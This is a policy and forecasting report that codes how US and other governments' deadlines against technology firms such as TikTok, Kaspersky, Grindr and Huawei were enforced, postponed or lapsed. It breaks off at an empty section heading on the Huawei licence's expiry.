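# How often governments enforce announced deadlines against technology firms

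## What counts as a deadline and how its outcome is recorded

Governments often give technology firms a public date by which they must sell a business, leave the country, move data onto local servers or start obeying a new law. The outcomes vary widely. Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 began on schedule in December 2025. The European Union postponed its rules for many high-risk AI systems by sixteen months, and the change became law six days before the rules were due to start. In the United States, President Trump repeatedly extended the deadline for the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok or see it banned.

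An announcement tells people planning around a deadline little about how likely it is to hold, because an official who privately expects to grant more time has good reason not to say so. The record of earlier deadlines is a better guide, but the rate calculated from it depends heavily on what its compiler counts as a deadline and as holding.

### Base rates and reference classes

Forecasters start from a base rate, which is the share of comparable past cases that ended in a given way. The cases they treat as comparable form the reference class. Beck points out in *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* that people often use the two terms interchangeably. The distinction is useful because choosing the class takes judgment, after which working out the rate is only division.

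Suppose an imaginary country's communications ministry has set ten deadlines for messaging apps to register. It blocked the app in four cases and granted an extension in four, and in the other two the app registered in time. An eleventh app now faces a deadline. Someone who knows nothing else should put the chance of a block at 40 percent. Suppose also that a court had approved the block in advance in six of the ten cases, and that the ministry blocked the app in three of those six and in one of the other four. If a court has also approved a block for the eleventh app, a forecaster can use only those six cases and estimate 50 percent, though from less evidence. Both calculations are correct, but whether the second gives a better forecast depends on whether court approval really changes what the ministry does, and six cases are too few to establish that.

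In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team in Israel that was writing a school textbook on decision making. The team guessed that a draft would take about two years. Kahneman then asked its curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. The book took eight years, though Kahneman calls the close match with the expert's figures a fluke, and one man's memory is weak evidence anyway. Still, the expert had known these facts and had not used them in his own guess. Kahneman advises starting with the prediction one would make knowing only the category, then adjusting for whatever is special about the case.

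### Which announcements count

An announced deadline is a public date by which a government says a ban, penalty or obligation will apply to a firm or class of firms. To be counted, a case must also have a stated consequence and a demand that an outsider can identify.

Scholars of war and diplomacy use a similar test. Tim Sweijs of The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch research institute, collected 87 ultimata from 1920 to 2020. According to HCSS's *The Use and Utility of Ultimata in Coercive Diplomacy*, he defines an ultimatum as a specific demand, a deadline for compliance and the promise of violent punishment. Deadlines for technology firms have the same structure, except that the threatened punishment is a fine, a block or a lost permission instead of violence.

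The rule shuts out a good deal. A minister who tells a platform to clean itself up by the summer has named no consequence. Nor do official targets count, such as the US Congress's statement that the immigration service should process applications within 180 days, which Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* classes as a nonbinding time frame. (The Congressional Research Service is the research arm of Congress.)

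The biggest omission is pressure that never becomes public. *Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026) defines a threat of regulation broadly enough to cover private remarks in which an official only implies what might follow. In one example, a chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting regulator, wanted broadcasters to adopt a "Family Hour" policy for the sake of minors. "Here are some thoughts I have," the chairman later testified, and the broadcasters swiftly complied. Such a remark can't be coded as a deadline. Firms that give way at this stage never receive a public date, so the public dates probably come disproportionately from disputes in which quieter pressure had already failed. The rates therefore describe open confrontations and will understate how often governments get what they want from technology firms.

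### Kinds of deadline

Statutes set some deadlines. The best-known example is the TikTok law, which bars app stores and hosting companies from distributing or maintaining the app starting 270 days after enactment. The president could grant one extension of up to 90 days if a path to a qualifying sale had emerged (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The law was enacted on 24 April 2024 (U.S. Code, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 123*), so the ban was due on 19 January 2025.

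An official chooses which firm to target with an individual order. The TikTok law also gives the president this kind of choice. If the president determines that another app is under a foreign adversary's control, a new 270-day period starts from that determination.

When a government issues a temporary licence, it has already imposed a restriction and suspends part of it until a set date, which is the deadline. For example, after the US Commerce Department restricted exports to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in May 2019, it let some dealings continue under a licence with an end date.

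Regulators also issue ultimatums, in a letter or a public statement, threatening to block a service unless the firm removes certain material or appoints a local representative within a set number of days. These deadlines tend to be short, and the regulator can usually extend them with another letter.

Laws that cover many firms often start in phases. Under the EU's AI Act, duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce those duties a year later, and providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. This report counts each pairing of a date with a demand as a separate case, so a single law can supply several.

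### Automatic and discretionary deadlines

A deadline is automatic if its consequence takes effect by law unless somebody acts to stop it, and discretionary if an official has to impose the consequence. Statutory dates, licence expiries and phased start dates are usually automatic, while regulators' ultimatums are usually discretionary. Orders to single firms can be either, depending on their wording.

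The distinction comes from American law on deadlines that Congress sets for federal agencies. Most of these deadlines carry no penalty, and agencies have used that in their defense. In *Gazlay v. Busey* (1993), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the Coast Guard conceded that Congress had given it ten months to act. It argued that the limit was still not mandatory, because a time limit binds an agency only if the statute also specifies a consequence for missing it. Congress sometimes specifies one through a "hammer", a default that takes effect if the agency does nothing. Under a 1984 law on hazardous waste, certain disposal methods would become illegal if the regulations for them were late. The Congressional Research Service calls such provisions "self-enforcing" and judges them fairly effective at speeding agencies up, but says they also lead to rushed rules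 and neglected duties elsewhere.

Hammers also change how firms behave. In *Statutory Hammers*, Lipton (2026) compares two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law. Congress wrote strict mortgage lending standards into the statute, many of which would apply automatically if the new consumer finance regulator issued no rules within eighteen months of opening. Lenders argued over the details but did not sue, and the rules took effect. Congress set no default figure for the fees that merchants pay on debit card purchases. The central bank's cap on those fees was challenged in court soon after it appeared in 2011, and a federal judge struck it down in 2025. That ruling is on appeal.

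Two examples chosen by an advocate of hammers are not much evidence, and the financial crisis also added pressure for the mortgage rules. But the mechanism is believable, because a firm gains nothing by stalling if a harsher default takes effect at the deadline.

An automatic deadline can still be moved, and how firm it is depends a lot on how hard it is to stop. Huawei's licence was due to expire on 15 May 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, extended it to 13 August with a rule of a page or two, *Temporary General License* (2020), which changed the date in three places. The rule was exempt from the usual public notice and comment, and it took effect the day the licence was due to expire. The EU's high-risk AI rules also had an automatic start date, but delaying them took a new regulation and the EU's full lawmaking process. The Council,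 where the member governments sit, gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, and the regulation was published on 24 July, "at the very last minute", according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*.

### The outcome codes

Each deadline gets one of six outcomes.

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Took effect | The announced ban, penalty or obligation applied within 30 days of the date |
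| Complied | A named firm met the demand, or a settlement the government accepted, before the measure applied |
| Postponed | The government formally moved the date or paused enforcement |
| Lapsed | Thirty days after the date there was no compliance, no penalty and no formal extension |
| Blocked | A court stopped the measure before it applied |
| Withdrawn | The government dropped the demand, or replaced it with a materially weaker one, before it applied |

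The 30 days allow for a regulator that acts a week or two late. They also separate "postponed" deadlines, where the government publishes a new date and so formally maintains its demand, from "lapsed" ones, where it says nothing and leaves unclear whether the demand still stands.

"Complied" applies only to orders to named firms. When a law covers thousands of companies, some obey early, some late and some never, so there is no single date on which the whole industry complied. Such a law counts as "took effect" when its duties begin. This standard is easier to meet than the one for an order to a single firm, because a legal duty can begin without any company doing anything. A high rate for broad laws would therefore partly reflect the coding, and it should not be applied to an ultimatum against a single platform.

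When two events happen in succession, the earlier one determines the deadline's outcome. If a ban applies on Sunday and the government suspends it on Monday, the ban counts as having taken effect, and the suspension is recorded under the second code. If the suspension comes first, the deadline counts as postponed. The EU, for example, postponed its high-risk rules. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for stand-alone systems, such as those that employers use in hiring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. Other parts of the same Act went ahead on 2 August, so they count as having taken effect.

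The second code records the position a year after the date, or on 6 December 2026 for dates less than a year old. "Standing" means the first outcome still holds, for example because the measure is in force or the settlement is intact. "Reversed" means a measure took effect but the government or a court lifted, suspended or struck it down within the year. "Unresolved" means the demand is still open, with neither a measure in force nor a settlement. Many postponed and lapsed deadlines are coded this way.

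### A date can hold without a penalty

A deadline counts as held if the measure takes effect on time or the firm complies first. Whether anybody then pays a fine and whether the measure works are separate questions. Australia's social media ban for children started on time, yet six months later 85 percent of Australians aged 12 to 15 were still using social media, according to a study reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice*. In response, the government announced a doubling of the maximum penalty, according to The Straits Times' *Australia toughens kids’ social media ban, doubles potential penalties for tech firms* (2026). The deadline still counts as held, although a forecast that most children would be off these platforms by June would have been badly wrong.

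The AI Act deliberately starts some duties before the penalties for breaking them. Other penalties under the Act began to apply on 2 August 2025, but fines on providers of general-purpose models did not, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act*. For a year, these providers had legal duties that the Commission could not fine them for breaking. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). That date also held in the sense that the powers now exist, which is different from the Commission using them to fine a company.

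Bettors have lost money over this difference. On the prediction market Polymarket, users had staked almost $120 million on whether the United States would ban TikTok before May 2025. Under the rules listed in Struct's *TikTok banned in the US before May 2025*, the ban "must have gone into effect". TikTok shut itself down on the Saturday evening before the law applied and came back on Sunday, after President-elect Trump promised that companies keeping it online would face no liability. Holders of a digital token, who vote on disputed bets, ruled that the ban had happened. DL News' *Polymarket bettors rebel over prediction market’s call on TikTok closure in US* quotes the organiser of a petition against the ruling, who thought a ban required "some measure of enforcement". Voters who supported the ruling replied that a law is still a law even if nobody enforces it.

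The question is ambiguous because both readings are reasonable. A later market, listed in Struct's *TikTok banned again before May*, had tighter wording. It would pay out if a ban became "legally enforceable for any amount of time", even if the government took no action. Under the codes above, the January date took effect, because the prohibition applied on the Sunday and the app had gone from the Apple and Google stores. On the Monday, an executive order directed the Attorney General not to enforce the law for 75 days (International IDEA, *TikTok ban delayed after executive order*, 2025), so the second code is "reversed". Forecasting fines against Apple or Google would have required a different question, and a forecast should state which question it answers.

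### Single deadlines and whole disputes

A dispute consists of all the deadlines a government sets for the same demand, and it counts as one case. Its outcome is that of the last deadline, and it stays open while any deadline is still to come.

Both counts are necessary because people may want to know whether a particular deadline will hold or how the whole dispute will end. In early May 2020, a supplier to Huawei might have wanted to know whether the licence would end on the 15th. The relevant record for that question is the one of single deadlines, and the Commerce Department had already extended this licence more than once. A supplier deciding whether to build next year's business on the licence would have needed to know how such disputes end. This one ended in August 2020, when the department let the licence expire and replaced it with a narrower permanent authorisation, as Thompson Hine's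 *Commerce Confirms Expiration of Temporary General License for Huawei Transactions* (2020) reported. Counting only deadlines also gives the longest disputes the most weight, which the calculation of the rates has to allow for.

Kahneman recommended this kind of double check in an interview in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023). Asked how to choose a reference class, he guessed that Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford expert on the method, would say, "Pick more than one reference class to which this problem belongs." According to the interview, the forecast is probably about right if the statistics agree, and needs more thought if they don't. With government deadlines the two counts will often disagree, since a government can move a date five times and still enforce the sixth.

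## US orders to sell or stop operating: TikTok and other firms

Between 2020 and 2026, the US government set twelve deadlines for ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to the country. The government postponed seven of them, courts blocked two, one lapsed, and one took effect for about a day before a new president suspended it. ByteDance met the last deadline a day early, in January 2026, through a deal that left it with just under 20 percent of the new company. TikTok's case is not typical, since other foreign firms under similar orders have received far fewer extensions.

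### The 2020 orders

In August 2020 President Trump signed two orders against ByteDance under different laws. The first, on 6 August, used his emergency economic powers to prohibit dealings with the company after 45 days, and left the Commerce Department to define which dealings. The second, on 14 August, gave ByteDance 90 days, until 12 November, to undo its 2017 purchase of Musical.ly, a lip-syncing app with many American users that it had later folded into TikTok. This order followed a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies chaired by the Treasury secretary that checks foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks.

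The Commerce Department planned to make app stores drop TikTok on 20 September and hosting firms cut it off on 12 November. On 19 September, after Trump approved in principle a deal with Oracle and Walmart, the department postponed the first date by a week. Hours before the new deadline, a federal judge in Washington blocked the app-store ban. A judge in Pennsylvania, where three TikTok creators had sued, blocked the November measures on 30 October. Both judges thought Trump had probably exceeded his powers under the emergency law, which does not let a president restrict the exchange of "informational materials" such as films and photographs.

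Neither ruling affected the order to sell. CFIUS extended ByteDance's deadline by fifteen days and then by another seven, to 4 December. That date passed with no sale, no further extension and no lawsuit. President Biden ended the ban in June 2021 by revoking the first order, but he left the order to sell in place. It had no practical effect for the next four years.

### The 2024 law takes effect

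In April 2024, Congress dealt with the doubt about presidential power by writing the ban into a statute that names ByteDance and TikTok. The statute put the legal risk on the American app stores and hosting firms, which face civil fines of up to $5,000 per user for carrying the app, according to the journalist Charlie Savage. With 170 million American users, the theoretical total is $850 billion.

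ByteDance and TikTok sued within two weeks. TikTok (2024) argued in its petition that it had no real choice between selling and shutting down, because the sale Congress demanded was impossible. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the challenge on 6 December 2024 (Fortune, 2024), and the Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline.

The outgoing Biden administration said it would leave enforcement to Trump. TikTok replied that its service providers needed a firmer assurance, and it shut down at about 10:30 p.m. Eastern time on Saturday 18 January. It came back roughly 12 to 14 hours later, once Trump had given the providers that assurance. Apple and Google were more cautious and kept the app out of their stores until 13 February, when they had a letter from the new Attorney General.

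The deadline took effect automatically, and some of the world's largest companies acted on it that weekend even though officials did nothing to enforce it.

### Five pauses

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump paused enforcement for 75 days. Four more orders followed, the last of which, the White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* (2025), lists the others. On 4 April, Trump extended the pause from 5 April to 19 June. On 19 June he extended it to 17 September, and on 16 September to 16 December. Each of these three extensions came no more than a day before the pause was due to end, so app stores had at most a day's notice. Trump issued the fifth order early, on 25 September, because a deal was in sight, and gave the parties 120 days to finish it, until 23 January 2026.

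Trump did not use the law's single 90-day extension, which would have expired by 19 April 2025. To grant it, he needed "evidence of significant progress" toward a sale, according to CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban*. He also had to certify to Congress that binding legal agreements were in place, according to Net Influencer's account of a later lawsuit. No such agreements existed in January 2025. His five orders suspended enforcement for 368 days. The plaintiffs in the later lawsuit count more than 450 days, which is about the sum of the orders' lengths, but the fifth order began while the fourth was still running.

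In the first order, the White House's *Application of Protecting Americans From Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act to TikTok* (2025), Trump cited his constitutional responsibility for national security and foreign policy. The law began to apply to TikTok the day before he took office, which he said left him no time to review the intelligence on TikTok, judge the protections it had already adopted or negotiate a solution. He also wanted to avoid abruptly shutting down a platform that 170 million Americans used. These are decent reasons for a first pause but much weaker ones for the fourth, which he ordered after almost eight months in office.

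The legal objection is that Trump was suspending a statute. Presidents have always had some freedom to decide which cases to bring, but these orders went well beyond declining to sue. Trump instructed the Attorney General to tell each provider in writing that it had not broken the law and was not liable for anything it had done since 19 January. He barred the Justice Department from penalizing conduct during the pauses, even after they ended, and claimed that states and private parties had no right to enforce the law. Savage reported that the department sent letters to companies including Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and T-Mobile.

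It is uncertain whether such a letter would protect a company from a future administration. Brookings' *The TikTok ban that wasn't* estimated the potential liability at close to a trillion dollars. Google's lawyers called the risk "hypothetical", and the firms continued to provide services to TikTok. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) compared the pauses to President Obama's programs that shielded groups of immigrants from deportation, and predicted that nobody would be able to challenge the pauses in court. American courts hear a case only if the disputed action has concretely injured the person bringing it, and it is hard to identify anyone injured by TikTok's continued operation.

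Brookings also argued that the pauses weakened the pressure to sell. China's government had to approve any deal, and it had little reason to do so if it believed Trump would never enforce the ban. This looked right for eight months, but in September Trump said that the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had given "the go-ahead" in a phone call. The pauses therefore did not prevent a deal, though they may have made its terms gentler. The deal valued TikTok's American business at about $14 billion, roughly what analysts think it earns from advertising in a year. We can't know whether a firm deadline would have produced better terms or a shutdown.

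### Whether the joint venture meets the law

The TikTok deal closed on 22 January 2026. According to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes*, the software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX together own 45 percent of the new joint venture. Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold nearly a third, and ByteDance itself kept 19.9 percent. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, has one of the seven board seats.

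The law sets two tests for a "qualified divestiture", both quoted in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026). The president must determine that a foreign adversary no longer controls the app, and the law sets the threshold for foreign ownership at a 20 percent stake. He must also determine that the deal rules out any "operational relationship" between the American business and its former affiliates. Such a relationship includes cooperating on the recommendation algorithm, which chooses the videos each user sees, or agreeing to share data.

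ByteDance's stake passes the ownership test by a tenth of a percentage point, so the argument is about the second test. Trump determined that the deal passes it because the joint venture runs the algorithm and the code and decides what content to remove. An American company stores the sensitive user data, outside security partners monitor software updates and data flows, and any recommendation model that uses American data must be retrained. CBS News (2025) reported in *Trump signs order paving way for TikTok deal to avoid U.S. ban* that a senior White House official was "100% confident" that the plan was lawful. Supporters can add that Congress left the determination to the president.

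Critics focus first on the algorithm, which the joint venture licenses from ByteDance and retrains. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, pointed out that divestment "was not the law's only requirement" and that the law also prohibits cooperation on the algorithm. The White House has promised that Americans will still see videos from the rest of the world. Ari Lightman, a professor of digital media at Carnegie Mellon University, told CBS News that this would require the American algorithm to interact with the original. Reuters had reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that ByteDance would keep ownership of TikTok's US business operations but give up control of the data, content and algorithm. TikTok's own lawyers had told the courts that cutting ties would create "a fundamentally different platform" and that rebuilding the algorithm would take years.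 The separation took four months, so either the lawyers exaggerated or some ties remain.

The critics have the better argument on the wording of the law. A licence could comply with the law if ByteDance had handed over a copy of the code and had no further involvement with it, but that is hard to believe when the video feed is shared globally. However, the president's determination stands unless a court overturns it.

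The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel has since sided with the administration on a related question, whether TikTok is still banned from federal devices. A 2022 law bans the app if ByteDance or "an entity owned by ByteDance" provides it. In July 2026 the office concluded that "owned" means a controlling stake, so the new TikTok falls outside the ban. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* mocked this reading and argued that Congress should repeal the law if it thinks the new app is safe. The White House budget director lifted the device ban on 10 August (Vought, 2026, *Rescission of M-23-13*). None of this helps much to settle the question of operational ties, because the opinion starts from the president's determination and its evidence that the joint venture is independent is a letter from the venture's own general counsel.

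In March 2026 two California software engineers who own shares in TikTok's competitors asked the federal appeals court in Washington to declare the extensions and the deal unlawful. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case: Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump* summarizes both sides. The engineers say that ByteDance still owns the algorithm and runs the e-commerce and marketing, and that Trump turned down a lawful bid worth $6 billion more. A former ByteDance employee joined them in April, saying that he lost his job and his stock lost value because of the deal. The government argues that all three lack standing and sued too late. It counts the 90-day limit for a challenge from the order of 25 September 2025, while the petitioners count from the deal's closing in January. In July the court left the government's motion to dismiss to the judges who will hear the full case. The case was still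 open in November.

This report codes the January deadline as "complied" because the government accepted the deal. A reader who agrees with the critics could code it as "withdrawn" instead, on the view that Trump replaced the law's demand with a materially weaker one. The choice affects the rates, because only "complied" counts as a deadline that held.

### The other presidential orders

TikTok's case was unusual among orders of the same legal type. Under the law that CFIUS administers, the president can prohibit a foreign purchase of an American business or, if the purchase has already closed, order the buyer to sell. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) lists all eleven such orders up to August 2026. It marks two as not enforced: TikTok's 2020 order and a prohibition on Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel.

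That would suggest nine of the eleven orders held, a far better record than TikTok's. But the list gives only years and names, not deadlines or who complied when, and it includes two quite different kinds of order.

Four of the orders blocked purchases that had not yet closed. The targets were the chip equipment maker Aixtron in 2016, the chipmakers Lattice in 2017 and Qualcomm in 2018, and U.S. Steel in 2025. Giving up a deal is much easier than selling a business one already runs, and the would-be buyers of the three technology firms dropped their plans within about a week. But Trump let the U.S. Steel purchase proceed in June 2025 in exchange for a security agreement and a "golden share", which gives the government a say over certain company decisions, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). The coded table excludes all four cases because nobody had to sell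 or stop operating anything. Adding the three technology cases would raise the share of deadlines that held.

The other seven orders required a foreign owner to give up something it had already bought. The oldest, from 1990, involved an aircraft parts maker. The remaining six involved TikTok (in 2020), HieFo, Jupiter Systems, Ralls, StayNTouch and MineOne.

The simplest case is HieFo, a California chip company whose co-founder and head is a Chinese citizen. In 2024 it bought a chip business from the aerospace firm Emcore for about $3 million. On 2 January 2026, Trump ordered HieFo to unwind the purchase within 180 days, by 1 July. By early March, HieFo had sold itself to the American chip company Semtech for about $34 million, and CFIUS had raised no objection, according to Semiconductor Today's *Semtech expands data-center portfolio by acquiring HieFo for $34m* (2026). Because HieFo's owners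 could comply and make a large profit, the case was not a hard test of whether the government would enforce its deadline.

Jupiter Systems, also based in California, makes equipment for showing many video feeds across a wall of screens, and its customers include the US military. The Chinese company Suirui bought it in 2020 without telling CFIUS. On 8 July 2025, Trump gave Suirui 120 days to sell, which made the deadline 5 November. CFIUS extended the deadline twice, the second time to 3 February 2026, as PYMNTS reported. Suirui missed that deadline, and the Justice Department sued six days later.

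The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026) describes the case against Suirui. The company said it was willing to sell on reasonable terms. It argued that CFIUS had violated its right to due process by withholding the unclassified evidence, and that the government could hardly claim an emergency over a purchase completed years earlier. The court let Suirui raise the due process defense but found that it had received enough information to respond. The court also found that Suirui had "extensive opportunities to divest". On 26 May it transferred control of Jupiter to a receiver, a court-appointed manager, while the case continues.

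The February deadline is coded as lapsed under the 30-day rule, because the receiver was appointed 112 days after it and a lawsuit alone does not count as a penalty. The code is a little misleading, since the government plainly had not given up. A forecaster who cares about the final result should give more weight to the receiver's appointment than to the code.

The Jupiter lawsuit was the first of its kind since Congress passed the law in 1988. The deadline in an order to sell is binding, but if the owner keeps the business, nothing happens until the Attorney General goes to court. In practice, the government therefore chooses whether to enforce these deadlines. The Jupiter case makes the threat of a lawsuit more believable than it was in December 2020, when ByteDance's deadline passed and the government did not sue.

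The Congressional Research Service's list does not settle what happened on the date in the last three cases:

- Ralls, a company linked to the Chinese machinery maker Sany, had until 27 December 2012 to sell four wind farm projects in Oregon. It sued, and in 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the government should have shown it the unclassified evidence. The two sides settled in 2015.
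- Shiji, a Chinese software company, had until 4 July 2020 to sell StayNTouch, which makes software for hotels. It sold the firm to an American hotel operator later that year.
- MineOne, a cryptocurrency mining company with Chinese owners, had until 10 September 2024 to sell a site within a mile of a strategic military installation. An American mining company had agreed to buy the site shortly before President Biden signed the order.

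Ralls and StayNTouch were apparently sold after their first deadlines. If so, those deadlines were either postponed or lapsed, depending on whether CFIUS formally granted more time. MineOne may well have complied. The table lists all three without an outcome because classifying them would require the closing date of each sale and a record of any extensions.

### Grindr and Kaspersky

CFIUS usually obtains the outcome it wants without the president's involvement. In 2025 it reviewed 347 filings, and companies abandoned seven deals after CFIUS could not resolve its concerns or they refused its conditions. The dating app Grindr is the best-known case of a completed purchase being reversed without a presidential order. *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (Jackson, 2020) describes the concern as foreign access to Americans' personal information. Grindr's Chinese owner, Beijing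 Kunlun, agreed in May 2019 to sell the app by 30 June 2020, and sold it to a group of investors for about $600 million that June.

Kunlun negotiated the date and then announced it to its shareholders, so it was probably easier to meet than a date the government picked alone. Many other owners who settle with CFIUS never disclose a date.

On 20 June 2024 the US Commerce Department announced that the antivirus company Kaspersky, which is based in Moscow, could no longer do business with Americans. The government was not trying to find a new owner for the company. The department said the Russian government might use Kaspersky's software to spy on Americans or install malicious code. From 20 July Kaspersky could not sign up new American customers. From 29 September other companies could not resell its products, and Kaspersky could not send updates to existing American customers. Antivirus software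 soon becomes useless without updates.

Both deadlines took effect as scheduled. Kaspersky began closing its American business on 20 July and laid off its staff there. In September it moved its American customers to another company's product, UltraAV, and some were surprised to find the new program already installed. The ban was still in force a year later.

It is unclear whether a ban holds better than an order to sell, because Kaspersky is the only clear case of a ban that held. An order to sell may be easier to delay, since a sale needs a buyer, a price and sometimes a foreign government's permission, and any of these can be used as an excuse for more time. But Kaspersky's customers could also switch to a rival in an afternoon, while TikTok's users had audiences and incomes they could not take with them. TikTok was facing a ban as well in January 2025, and its popularity seems to have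 mattered more than the legal form.

### The coded deadlines

Twelve of the nineteen coded deadlines concern TikTok. They count as only one of the five disputes in the table, because each was meant to end ByteDance's control of the American business. A postponed deadline is coded "standing" if a settlement was in place a year later and "unresolved" if the demand was still open. The 2020 bans on TikTok are "unresolved" because the separate order to sell remained, even though Biden revoked the order behind the bans.

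| Deadline | Firm and demand | Outcome within 30 days | Status a year later, or on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 September 2020 | TikTok: leave app stores | Postponed | Unresolved |
| 27 September 2020 | TikTok: leave app stores | Blocked | Unresolved |
| 12 November 2020 | TikTok: lose hosting and other services | Blocked | Unresolved |
| 12 November 2020 | TikTok: sale by ByteDance | Postponed | Unresolved |
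| 27 November 2020 | TikTok: sale by ByteDance | Postponed | Unresolved |
| 4 December 2020 | TikTok: sale by ByteDance | Lapsed | Unresolved |
| 19 January 2025 | TikTok: sale or ban | Took effect | Reversed |
| 5 April 2025 | TikTok: sale or ban | Postponed | Standing |
| 19 June 2025 | TikTok: sale or ban | Postponed | Standing |
| 17 September 2025 | TikTok: sale or ban | Postponed | Standing |
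| 16 December 2025 | TikTok: sale or ban | Postponed | Standing |
| 23 January 2026 | TikTok: sale or ban | Complied | Standing |
| 30 June 2020 | Grindr: sale by Kunlun | Complied | Standing |
| 20 July 2024 | Kaspersky: no new US customers | Took effect | Standing |
| 29 September 2024 | Kaspersky: no updates or resale | Took effect | Standing |
| 5 November 2025 | Jupiter Systems: sale by Suirui | Postponed | Unresolved |
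| First extended date, before February 2026 | Jupiter Systems: sale by Suirui | Postponed | Unresolved |
| 3 February 2026 | Jupiter Systems: sale by Suirui | Lapsed | Unresolved |
| 1 July 2026 | HieFo: sale of former Emcore business | Complied | Standing |
| 27 December 2012 | Ralls: sale of wind farm projects | Not coded | Not coded |
| 4 July 2020 | StayNTouch: sale by Shiji | Not coded | Not coded |
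| 10 September 2024 | MineOne: sale of mining site | Not coded | Not coded |

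## US export controls: temporary licences, grace periods and suspended rules

When the US government restricts sales to a foreign technology company, it often allows some dealings to continue until a set date. The table at the end of this section lists ten such dates. The restriction took effect on three of them, the government postponed six, and in the remaining case it dropped its demand. Six of the ten dates come from Huawei's temporary licence, which the Commerce Department extended five times.

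### How a temporary licence works

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's register of foreign companies and people that it believes are acting, or might act, against US security or foreign policy interests. Sending a listed company goods, software or technology covered by US export rules requires a licence, even when shipping from a third country. The department reviewed applications to supply Huawei under a "presumption of denial", so suppliers had to expect a refusal.

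A temporary general licence lets suppliers carry out transactions that meet its conditions without applying for individual licences. Its expiry is an automatic deadline, because the original licence requirement then returns unless an official publishes a rule extending the general licence.

Removing a company from the list is harder than adding one. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the committee that runs the list, drawn from Commerce and several other departments, can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one or change its entry. The Huawei licence only softened the effect of the listing and left the company on the list.

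### Five extensions for Huawei

The US Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List on 16 May 2019. Four days later it issued a temporary licence valid through 19 August. (One paragraph of the official notice gives 14 August, but the binding text gives 19 August.) The licence allowed suppliers to maintain networks that were already running, support Huawei phones already on sale, tell Huawei about security flaws and work with it on 5G standards.

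In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Issues Limited Exemptions on Huawei Products* (2019), Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the exemptions would give telecoms operators "time to make other arrangements" and the department time to decide on long-term measures. He mentioned existing phone users and rural broadband networks in particular. Most of the announcements that followed also mentioned rural carriers. Their trade association later told the department that as many as a quarter of them used Huawei equipment.

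The first extension took effect on 19 August, the day the licence was due to end, and moved the end date to 18 November. The department wanted to give consumers "the necessary time to transition away from Huawei equipment", according to FreightWaves' *More Huawei affiliates added to Entity List*. The new rule, published in the Federal Register (2019), also removed the permission for work on 5G standards and clarified that the licence did not cover equipment for making chips. Suppliers now had to get a written statement from Huawei about how it would use each item.

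In November the department again moved the date on the last day, this time to 16 February 2020. Ross said that without the extension, customers in some of the most remote parts of the country would be "left in the dark", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

The third extension came on 13 February, three days before the deadline, but lasted only until 1 April. In *Department of Commerce Renews Temporary General License for 45 Days* (2020), the U.S. Department of Commerce cited rural networks and global network security, and said it would use the 45 days to decide whether more extensions were needed. Also on 13 February, the Justice Department announced racketeering conspiracy charges against Huawei, so the government was not being lenient with the company itself.

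In March, about three weeks before the 45 days were due to end, the department asked the public whether the licence should continue and extended it to 15 May to leave time for answers. It said the request showed that it was "trying to find a permanent solution" (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2020). The law firm Akin Gump wrote in *Commerce Offers 15-Day Comment Period on Huawei TGL* (2020) that this might be the last extension, but on 15 May the department added another 90 days.

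The May announcement contained a much clearer warning than the earlier ones. The trade publication AJOT carried it under the headline *DOC issues expected final 90 day extension of temporary general license authorizations*. The department said it might cut back or eliminate the permitted activities after 13 August. It told companies to work out how losing the licence would affect them and to be ready to apply for individual licences.

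By then the department had extended the licence all five times it was due to expire. A forecaster who relied on that record alone would have expected a sixth extension and been wrong. The words "expected final" were weak evidence, because officials also issue warnings when they intend to grant more time. The instruction to prepare individual applications was better evidence, since it described what would happen after the licence ended. The department had also already collected the comments it needed for a final decision.

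### Why the licence finally expired

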